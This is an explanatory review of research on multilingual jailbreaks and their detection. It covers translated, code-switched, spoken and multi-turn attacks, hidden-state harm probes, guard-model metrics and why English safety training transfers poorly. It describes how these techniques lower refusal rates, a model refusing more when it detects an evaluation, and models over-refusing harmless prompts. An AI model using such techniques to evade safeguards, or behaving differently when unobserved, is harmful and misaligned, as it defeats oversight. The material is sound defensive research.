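# Multilingual jailbreak detection and language-insensitive representations of harmful intent in large language models

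## What is a multilingual jailbreak, and what is meant to stop it?

A jailbreak is an input written to get a language model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. A multilingual jailbreak works partly or entirely by making the request in a language in which that training is less effective.

Suppose a user asks a chat model, in English, for help breaking into someone else's computer, and the model declines. The user then pastes in a Swahili machine translation of the same request, and the model answers it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured how often small open models from 2024 refused 572 harmful prompts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7% in English and 38.6% in Swahili, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused 89.5% in English and 22.9% in Swahili. Commercial models do better. *Multilingual jailbreaking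 of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that translation alone now seldom works on those it tested, which were of the GPT-4o generation.

Safety training and guard models are the two defences meant to stop a model from answering such a request. In safety training, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, so refusal is learned in the same weights the model uses for everything else. A guard model is a separate classifier that checks the prompt or the answer and blocks it if necessary. It can be used with any chat model and needs no access to that model's internals. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set the same condition for their detector, MLJailDe, which uses only the text of the prompt. Combining the two defences helps only where they fail on different prompts, and if both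 learned mostly from English, the same Swahili sentence can get past both.

A hybrid approach uses the chat model's own internal state to detect harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, built such a detector and found that it matched or beat Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model with 8 billion parameters, across several jailbreak methods. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, and Jiang and colleagues object that these signals may shift when the input language changes.

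Swahili is a "low-resource" language, meaning that relatively little text and tooling exists for it. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually estimate a language's resource level from its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Aziz and colleagues count a language as high-resource above 1% of the archive, medium between 0.1% and 1%, and low below 0.1%. Marx and Dunaiski put Swahili's share at 0.0095%. The measure is coarse. Afrikaans has the same share, but it is closely related to Dutch, so a model can probably apply to it much of what it learned from better-covered languages. Studies also use different thresholds.

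### Reading harm from hidden states

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in models of this size. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen of them, and each layer adds something to it. In Zhao and colleagues' notation:

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

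The vector $h_t^l$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term applies a small neural network to each token separately. Through attention, the hidden state of the last token can carry information about the whole prompt, so most studies of harmful intent use hidden states from at or near the end of the prompt.

A linear probe is the standard way to check whether a hidden state contains some piece of information. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea for neural networks in general. The probe gives each number in the hidden state a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a probability:

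$$p(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

Researchers often fit one probe per layer to see at which layer the information becomes readable. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, fit theirs on safe and unsafe English prompts, then test on Swahili and three other African languages without refitting. A successful probe shows that the information is there in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but not that the model uses it.

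Subtraction gives an even simpler detector. Average the hidden states of many harmful prompts, average those of many harmless ones, and take the difference:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The harmfulness direction is the unit vector $v$ that points from the harmless cluster of hidden states to the harmful one. The score of a new prompt $x$ is $s(x) = h(x)^{\top}v$, which measures how far its hidden state $h(x)$ lies along this direction.

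In an invented example, each hidden state has two numbers. English harmful prompts average (6, 1) and English harmless ones average (2, 1). The difference is (4, 0), so the direction runs along the first number only, and a prompt's score is that number. A threshold of 4, halfway between the averages, separates the two groups. If translation into Swahili shifts every prompt by (−3, +5), the harmful average moves to (3, 6) and the harmless one to (−1, 6). The difference is still (4, 0), so the direction is unchanged, but the average harmful prompt now scores 3, which is below the English threshold.

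Oppong and colleagues call this same difference of means the *refusal* direction, but that term is better kept for a direction whose removal or addition changes whether the model refuses. One direction can meet both definitions, but a direction can also meet only one. Zhao and colleagues found that pushing hidden states along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along a separately extracted refusal direction tended to produce refusals without making the models treat the instructions as harmful.

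### When is a representation language-insensitive?

In the invented case, translation moved each prompt by about 5.8 units, and the two intents lay only 4 units apart. A classifier that grouped these prompts by nearness would sort them by language first. A language-insensitive representation has the opposite property, and it has to pass two tests. Translate a prompt, and its vector should stay nearly where it was. Change the prompt's intent, and the vector should move. In symbols, with $z(x)$ for the representation, $T(x)$ for a translation of the prompt and $x'$ for a similarly worded prompt with a different intent:

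$$\lVert z(x) - z(T(x)) \rVert \ll \lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert$$

A language-insensitive representation of harmful intent should change with a prompt's intent but not with its language. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A function that assigns the same vector to every prompt ignores language, but it can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A representation with a separate pair of clusters for each language registers every change of intent, but a boundary drawn in English doesn't show where to draw the one for Swahili. Jiang and colleagues' goal is for jailbreak prompts from all languages to form one cluster, well away from the harmless ones. Chat models come closest to grouping prompts by meaning in their middle layers, at what some researchers call the semantic bottleneck.

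The translation test assumes that the translation kept the original meaning, which it may not have. Researchers usually check this by back-translation, which means translating the text back into English and comparing it with the original. Aziz and colleagues report an average similarity of about 92 out of 100 for their harmful prompts in Swahili and 88 in Khmer. Even with averages this high, a model can misunderstand individual prompts. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) describes a case where GPT-4 mistook the word for a computer script for the script of a play. If the vector moves in such a case, it may be tracking what the model understood the text to mean.

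In a harder version of the test, Oppong and colleagues pair each literal translation with one that native speakers rewrote to fit local usage and culture while keeping the harmful intent. Real users write more like the rewritten versions.

### How researchers score detectors

A detector scores 100 invented Swahili prompts, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, using the direction from the two-number example. Ten harmful prompts score above 4 and the other 40 score between 1 and 4. Five harmless prompts score between 0 and 1 and the other 45 score below 0. The detector blocks every prompt that scores above its threshold and passes the rest to a chat model. Without the detector, the chat model would give harmful help on 30 of the 50 harmful prompts, including six of the ten that score above 4.

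| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (set on English) | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% | 20% | 33% | 0% | 48% |
| 1 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 91% | 100% | 95% | 10% | 0% |
| Below every score | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 0% |

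Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that lead to a harmful answer.

AUROC has no column because it does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts form 2,500 such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in all of them, so the AUROC is 1. Even so, the detector misses 40 of the 50 attacks at the English threshold.

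Aziz and colleagues found that a direction taken from high-resource languages still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones well in most low-resource languages, but thresholds carried over from the high-resource languages could be badly off. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the target language were often enough to improve the F1 score. So a high AUROC in Swahili means that a good threshold may exist, but the developer still has to find it.

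F1 can also mislead by giving similar scores to detectors that make very different errors. Jiang and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a small guard model from Meta, on 330 jailbreaks and 330 harmless prompts in eleven languages. Its precision was 95.1%, but its recall was only 52.7%, so it missed almost half the jailbreaks. Its F1 was 67.8%. At one extreme setting, their own detector had an F1 of 66.7%, with 100% recall and 50% precision. Because half the test prompts were harmless, those figures mean it flagged every prompt, as in the last row of the table, which makes it unusable at that setting.

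Precision also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, as might be the case in ordinary traffic, the 10% false positive rate in the table's third row means about 100 false alarms for each harmful prompt, and precision drops from 91% to around 1%. Recall and the false positive rate would not change.

Attack success rate can fall either because the model refuses more or because it fails to produce a usable answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates these causes for four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, while failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. For the same reason, the 61.4% of Swahili prompts that Llama did not refuse cannot all count as successful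 attacks.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Zhao and colleagues search the answer for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would require a new phrase list for every language. Aziz and colleagues use another model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify the answers. It agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample of 600, and when it was wrong, it more often labelled other answers as refusals than missed real ones.

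### Harmful requests, jailbreak techniques and prompt injections

The positive examples in such a test can be of three kinds. A harmful request asks plainly for something dangerous. A jailbreak technique is text placed around that request, such as a role to play, a persuasive story, or a string of characters that a search algorithm found to work. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the source of Jiang and colleagues' data, splits a typical jailbreak into a reusable template and a payload, which is the harmful request inserted into it. Some templates have no payload and only tell the model to comply with whatever the user asks.

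Translation fits this scheme awkwardly. Someone who translates an English request to get around a refusal is using a technique, but a Swahili speaker who writes in her own language may get unsafe answers without looking for a loophole. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) treats these as separate risks, intentional and unintentional. Both people might type the same sentence, and a detector that sees only the text cannot tell them apart.

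Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the terms, as Willison (2024) complained. It occurs when an application combines its developer's instructions with untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows instructions hidden in that text. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define a jailbreak by its goal and target, getting past the model's own safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding instructions that the model should trust. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is therefore an injection, even though nothing about it is harmful. If someone wraps a harmful request in role-play and sends it to a model with no developer instructions, the attack is only a jailbreak, because there are no such instructions to override. Many attacks are both jailbreaks and injections.

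Detectors also differ in these ways because of their training data. Aziz and colleagues derive their direction from plain harmful requests, Jiang and colleagues train on collected jailbreak prompts, and PromptGuard's developers designed it to detect injections as well as jailbreaks. A detector that has learned to spot wrappers may miss a plain harmful request in any language, including English.

The harmless half of the data matters as much as the harmful half. Aziz and colleagues use everyday instructions, which are easy negatives because they have nothing to do with harm. Zhao and colleagues add hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. A detector that reacts to the word "kill" could do well on the everyday instructions but badly on the hard negatives.

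## How much weaker are models' refusals in other languages?

In 2023, GPT-4 refused 99% of a list of harmful prompts in English and 17% of the same prompts in Zulu. Since then, researchers have measured refusal gaps of more than 50 percentage points between English and other languages in some models and almost none in others, and at least one model refused more often outside English. Much of that variation depends on which models and languages they tested and what they counted as a successful jailbreak.

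### Translated prompts in 2023

The Zulu figure comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, by Yong, Menghini and Bach. They used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful English instructions, into twelve languages. They then sent the translations to the June 2023 release of GPT-4 without any other jailbreak technique. After translating the answers back into English, they labelled each one by hand as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear.

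| Resource level | Attack success rate in each language | Success in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Zulu 53.1%, Scots Gaelic 43.1%, Hmong 28.9%, Guarani 16.0% | 79.0% |
| Medium | Bengali 13.3%, Thai 10.4%, Hebrew 7.1%, Ukrainian 2.3% | 21.9% |
| High | Hindi 6.5%, Arabic 3.7%, Mandarin 2.7%, Italian 0.6% | 11.0% |
| English, untranslated | 1.0% | (one attempt only) |

The 79% usually quoted for GPT-4 is the share of harmful prompts for which at least one of four translations into low-resource languages worked, as if an attacker kept switching languages until one got through. The rate for any single language was lower, with Zulu the highest at 53%. The combined rate is higher because other languages worked on some of the prompts where Zulu failed. If the four languages had succeeded independently, all four would have failed on 0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84 of the prompts, or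 about 16%, and the combined rate would have been 84%. The real figure is a little lower because the languages tended to succeed on the same prompts.

Each prompt was tried only once in English. An attacker who reworded each English prompt four times would probably also have succeeded more than 1% of the time, so it is fairer to compare the 1% success rate in English with 53% in Zulu or 16% in Guarani.

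Success rates were lower in Hmong and Guarani because about two-thirds of GPT-4's answers in each language were unclear, not because it refused more. Often it just identified the language or translated the prompt into English. It refused only 5% of the Hmong prompts.

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang, Pan and Bing distinguished accidental from deliberate harm. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages to make the MultiJail dataset. To test accidental harm, the researchers sent the prompts unmodified to GPT-4 and to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Both gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the English prompts. GPT-3.5's unsafe rate averaged 4.3% in high-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource ones, and GPT-4's averaged 3.6% and 10.2%. The researchers therefore claim that speakers of low-resource languages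 are about three times as likely to come across harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones.

GPT-3.5's average for low-resource languages is high mostly because of Bengali, at 28%. Its rate in Swahili was 7.9%, less than half its rate in Thai, a medium-resource language, and the same as in Vietnamese, which Deng and colleagues class as high-resource.

Both teams tested the same release of GPT-4, and they had five languages in common besides English. In four of the five, the success rates are within two points even though the prompts differ. In Bengali, for example, they are 13.3% and 12.7%. So the gap between the headline figures of 79% and 10% comes from the any-of-several rule and the choice of languages, and probably has little to do with the prompts. Deng and colleagues did not test Zulu or Scots Gaelic, where GPT-4 was weakest. Under the any-of-several rule, the success rate on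 GPT-4 for MultiJail's three low-resource languages is 22.9%.

To test deliberate attacks, Deng and colleagues put a widely shared English role-play prompt before each request. GPT-3.5's unsafe rate in English rose from 0.6% to 72.1%, and its average over the other nine languages was 80.9%. For GPT-4, the figures with the prompt were 28.3% in English and 40.7% on average in the other languages. The role-play prompt accounted for most of the increase, and a language's resource level made little further difference. When the researchers translated the prompt as well, GPT-3.5's average fell to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suspect that the model did not fully understand the translated instructions.

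Vicuna, an open model with no safety tuning of its own, gave unsafe answers to 57.1% of the English prompts but only 28.8% of those in low-resource languages, where most of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

### Several languages in one prompt

Multilingual speakers often mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, had GPT-4o blend the ten language versions of each MultiJail prompt into a single text, which contained about eight languages on average. The attack success rate rose from 13.7% in English to 26.0% on the mixed prompts for GPT-4o, from 16.3% to 33.6% for Llama 3 8B, and from 20.5% to 46.7% for Qwen 1.5 7B. Prompts in Javanese alone produced 60% to 80% of each rise, so mixing languages added only the remainder. The abstract gives the gain over English as 46.7%, but no model in the main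 results shows a gain that large, and the figure matches the attack success rate for Qwen on the mixed prompts.

GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B gave more harmful answers when prompts mixed more languages or used lower-resource ones. Even prompts that mixed just two languages, as many bilingual people do when they write, drew more harmful answers than prompts in one language. Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception, with a harmful-answer rate of 3.2% on the mixed prompts and 13.4% on prompts only in Korean. Yoo and colleagues point out that most MultiJail prompts came from a dataset that Anthropic published, so Anthropic may have trained Claude on them.

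Rates of unsafe answers are hard to compare across studies. Deng and colleagues found 0.6% of GPT-3.5's answers to the English MultiJail prompts unsafe, while Yoo and colleagues found 15.4% on the same prompts. Yoo and colleagues used a later release of GPT-3.5 and a different model as judge, and they counted an answer as a successful attack even if the harmful details came after a refusal. GPT-3.5 included a refusal phrase in 98.8% of those answers.

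Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, took the test to spoken requests. They translated 100 harmful prompts and 100 matched harmless ones from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, mixed the five languages in pairs, and turned everything into synthetic speech. Nine models that accept audio gave these average results on the harmful prompts:

| Spoken prompt | Refused | Off-target answer | Harmful help |
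|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English mixed with another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

All five languages are high-resource, so a shortage of training text can't easily explain the drop. When neither language was English, refusals fell by roughly 12 percentage points. About 7 of those points became off-target answers and fewer than 5 became harmful answers. GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 16.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 2.7% to 7.9%.

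Useful answers to harmless prompts fell from 70.9% to 55.7% between the top and bottom rows, which suggests that the models understood less. But Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that poor comprehension alone should have reduced harmful answers too, since a model that misses the request entirely can't give on-topic harmful help. Harmful answers rose instead, so total incomprehension can't be the explanation. Partial misunderstanding is still possible, where a model follows enough of the request to answer it but misses what makes it harmful.

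### Single prompts and long conversations

In May 2026, Marx and Dunaiski published a test of plain translation on seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini. They machine-translated MultiJail's English prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, then kept only the 47 whose back-translations were unusually close to the originals. Every model gave the fewest harmful answers in English, but the rates in the other languages were also low. Only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10%, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Language had no statistically significant effect on whether an answer was harmful (p = 0.089), but a test with so few prompts could easily miss a modest gap.

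They contrast this with an 83.5% unsafe rate for GPT-3.5 in Swahili in 2023 and conclude that newer safeguards have made translation less effective. The comparison doesn't work, because the 83.5% comes from MultiJail's deliberate scenario, which adds an English role-play prompt. Without that prompt, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the Swahili requests, so the Swahili results show no clear improvement. The Zulu results are better evidence of progress. In Zulu, the unsafe rate was 53% for GPT-4 in 2023 and at most 17.4% for each of these seven models, though the prompts and scoring differ.

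Conversations of several messages were far more effective. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 human-written conversations that spread a harmful goal over many turns. In English, their success rate ranged from 52.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% on GPT-4o-mini. They then had people, mostly native speakers, correct the first machine-translated message and continue the conversation with three of the models, adapting to the replies.

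| Language | Replayed script | Led by a person | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

In the replayed conversations, switching from English to Zulu made attacks less likely to succeed, so language alone doesn't explain the weakness. The models refused nearly all harmful English requests made in a single prompt, but those refusals failed when the harmful goal was spread over several messages. This doesn't make English the riskier language, since the researchers drew the conversations from jailbreaks that had already worked, and the English versions needed no translation. But English is a much less secure baseline than single-prompt tests suggest.

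Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower success in Zulu and Xhosa to bad translation. Those conversations produced more irrelevant and garbled answers, and success correlated with translation quality at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the quality measure. But translation quality was also lowest in the languages with the least web text, so a model that is poor at Xhosa would produce a similar correlation.

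The human-led conversations don't settle the question either. English, which needed no translation, gained 15.3 points, more than Zulu or Xhosa, so improvising could account for the whole improvement in those two languages. Skill also varied widely, with success rates for individual Zulu speakers ranging from 29% to 79%. For single prompts, Deng and colleagues found that translation quality hardly mattered. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 11.2% of machine-translated prompts and 10.2% of human-translated ones.

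*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* provides more direct evidence that poor understanding limits attacks on small models. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% across four lower-resource languages. Real refusals made up 70.1% of the audited non-harmful answers in English, compared with 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages. For models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and for closed models, refusal remained the most common kind of non-harmful answer in every language.

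### Gaps in newer models

The seven models Marx and Dunaiski tested date from 2024 and early 2025, well before the Claude 5.1 models that Anthropic released in September 2026. Tests on somewhat newer models have had mixed results on whether plain translation still works as a jailbreak.

*LSR* (2026) gives approximate refusal rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash of 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The test had only 14 prompts per language, so one prompt changes a rate by about 7 points, and the order of the four non-English languages means little. The drop from English to Igala is less likely to be due to chance. However, some of the answers that were not refusals may have been useless.

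*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) covers English and five Indian languages. One model refused harmful prompts more often in English, while another refused them more often in the Indian languages. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each model refused. In the last row, the prompts included an explicit cue that the exchange was an evaluation.

| Model and condition | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
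|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, deployment | 71.9% | 79.9% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, deployment | 80.9% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 66.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, explicit evaluation | 91.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% | 85.9% | 88.9% |

Gemma refused more in all five Indian languages than in English, while Qwen3 refused less in all of them, so a language's effect on refusals depends on the model. The evaluation cue, which marks the exchange as a test, also shrank Qwen3's gap between English and Kannada from 17 points to under 3. Qwen3 can evidently refuse these prompts in Kannada but does so less often without the cue. Benchmarks that are recognizable as tests may therefore understate the gap in ordinary use.

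### Developers' figures and refusals of harmless prompts

Developers could settle some of this by publishing refusal rates for each language. Anthropic has published only partial information about its 2026 models. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of harmless ones. Results on the harmful requests differed minimally across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. None of those seven is a low-resource language by MultiJail's thresholds, so the finding can't be extended to Swahili or Zulu.

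The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes only overall harmlessness and includes no refusal rate for a low-resource language. Overall, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Academic research fills only some of the gap. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found that little of the published work covers languages other than English.

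Gemma's 93% refusal rate in Kannada might mean that it is good at spotting harm in Kannada, or that it refuses many Kannada prompts whatever they ask. Telling which is true requires measuring how often it refuses harmless Kannada prompts.

Where researchers have measured how often models refuse harmless prompts, the rates vary widely by model. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused roughly 22% to 33% in most of the languages, and Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the least.

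In *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and several African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts. This is far above Anthropic's 0.06%, but the models differ, and the high rate may reflect hard negatives among the prompts. Refusal rates did not clearly differ between English and the African languages, but off-target answers were more common in the African languages. Speakers of those languages may therefore find the models less useful than English speakers do, but no more cautious.

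In SpeechJBB, SALMoNN, one of the nine audio models, went against the trend. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 24.8% on prompts in one language to 10.7% on mixes without English. This drop may reflect poor comprehension rather than better safety, because SALMoNN also refused 61.8% of the harmless single-language prompts and transcribed almost nothing correctly in a separate speech recognition test.

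## Why does safety training in English carry over only partly?

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on 200 harmful English prompts and on variants of them in dozens of other languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful help on none of the English prompts but on 13.7% of the others. Qwen3.5-27B did so on at most 0.5% of either set, and Llama-3.3-70B did so more often in English (13.0%) than in the other languages (5.3%). These results can't show why the models differ, because their pretraining, safety data and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) all differ. Finding the cause takes experiments that change one of these and hold the rest fixed.

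### Five candidate causes

| Candidate cause | What goes wrong | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Too few safety examples | The safety data contains few or no refusals in the language | Adding examples in that language closes the gap |
| Weak understanding | Pretraining included too little text in the language for the model to grasp requests reliably | Safety examples help little, ordinary text helps more, and off-target answers are common |
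| Mismatched generalisation | The model's abilities extend to the language, but its safety training does not | The gap is widest where the model understands enough to help but has not learned to refuse |
| Token splitting | The tokenizer breaks words into many small pieces, which may obscure their meaning | Among languages with equal amounts of text, those with finer splitting have larger gaps |
| Recognition without refusal | Hidden states register the harm, but no refusal follows | A probe detects harm in prompts that the model goes on to answer |

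Several of these explanations can be true at once. Token splitting and weak understanding usually occur together, because developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from strings that are frequent in their text, so a language with little text gets few whole words. The evidence conflicts on whether models recognize harmful prompts but fail to refuse them. Aziz and colleagues could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones in most low-resource languages. However, Oppong and colleagues found that prompts in four African languages connect only weakly to the safety-related directions they extracted from English, though they call this evidence correlational.

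Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) introduced the idea of mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken*. They argue that pretraining uses much more varied text than safety training, so a model gains abilities that safety training never covered. A jailbreak can work by putting a request in a form that relies on those abilities, where the model still follows instructions but has not learned to refuse. They work through an example using English text in a computer encoding, and list translation as another case. Earlier work had claimed that safety training generalises across languages, but Wei and colleagues advised caution about how far it does.

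Weak understanding and mismatched generalisation predict different effects from better pretraining. If weak understanding is the cause, a model that learns more Zulu should refuse more harmful requests in Zulu. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, the model could become more dangerous at first, because it could give useful answers to harmful requests without having learned to refuse them. Harmful answers would then be most common in languages the model knows moderately well. GPT-4's results from 2023 roughly fit this pattern. It gave far more harmful answers in Zulu than in Italian, a high-resource language, or in Guarani, where most of its answers were unclear.

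### The case for pretraining

In *The Language Barrier*, an early controlled study, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated harmful English prompts into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4. They measured a following rate, the share of answers that addressed the request at all, and a harmful rate, the share of those on-topic answers that were harmful. In the high-resource languages, the following rate was at least 98% and the harmful rate was 0% to 2%. In the low-resource languages, the following rate was 65% to 82% and the harmful rate was 25% to 38%.

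The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so it is higher than an attack success rate. Igbo had the highest harmful rate, 38%, but GPT-4 gave relevant answers to only 72% of the Igbo prompts, so it gave harmful answers to about 27% of all Igbo prompts.

To look for the cause, Shen and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, and trained it on a public set of conversations about harmful requests. They translated the set into ten languages, five high-resource and five low-resource, so that every language had the same examples. One version of the model learned to imitate the good answers (supervised fine-tuning). A second version had the same training followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the chat model to give answers that a separate reward model scores highly. The table also includes Meta's own chat version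 of Llama 2, but Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data was in.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Fine-tuned in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuned, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
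| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The base model's harmful rates in high-resource and low-resource languages differed by only 3 points. Fine-tuning widened the difference to 13 points, even though the safety data was balanced. When the model was trained on one language at a time, examples in a high-resource language lowered harmful rates only in high-resource languages, and examples in a low-resource language helped in neither group. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. RLHF could therefore hardly teach refusal in a low-resource language such as Hausa.

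Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem starts in pretraining. Because the safety data was balanced across languages, they rule out imbalance and attribute the problem to the model's poor grasp of some languages. But balanced data does not rule out other causes. The same small translation model produced all the non-English training data, and if it translated poorly into Kamba or Igbo, the examples in those languages were worse even though their number was equal. Splitting text in those languages into smaller tokens would also produce the same pattern. In addition, the base model gave on-topic answers to only a quarter to a third of prompts, so its harmful rates are based on a minority of its output.

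Shen and colleagues also tested pretraining directly, by repeating the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on multilingual text. The harmful rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in high-resource ones. Both fell by 2.4 points, so the gap between them did not change. This shows only a small general improvement, although Shen and colleagues read it as support for their explanation.

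An earlier comparison, in *All Languages Matter* (2023), is consistent with Shen and colleagues' conclusion. Llama 2's chat version was less safe than Vicuna in English but safer in other languages, which the researchers attribute to its stronger base model. But the two models also had different safety training, so the base model may not be the reason.

Newer models respond much better to multilingual safety data. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, then trained them to prefer the better of two answers. The average attack success rate across 60 languages fell from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Llama's refusals of matched harmless prompts barely changed, from 4.5% to 5.3%, so it had not started refusing everything. Olmo's rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, so some of its improvement probably came from refusing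 more prompts of all kinds. A shortage of safety examples therefore explains more of the gap in these models than it did in Llama 2. Broader pretraining may have made the extra examples usable, which would fit Shen and colleagues' account. However, averages over 60 languages can hide failures in the few with the least text.

### Evidence that English training transfers

Other experiments have found useful transfer from English. Most involve preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) started from Aya 23 8B, which had learned 23 languages in pretraining and instruction tuning but had not undergone preference training. They trained it using 50,000 prompts, either all in English or split among five languages, and compared the resulting models with the original in languages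 absent from the preference data. GPT-4 Turbo judged which answer was better.

Reinforcement learning on English data alone produced a model that won 46.3% of these comparisons and lost 39.3%, with the rest tied. A model trained on the same number of prompts spread over English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese won 54.9% and lost 35.5%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, transferred less, with a net gain of 2.0 points from English and 3.8 from the five languages. Under both methods, using five languages helped more than English alone, even though the amount of data stayed the same. Spreading the prompts over all 23 languages brought no further gain under reinforcement learning. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a guard model, which improved most when its training languages rose from two to four.

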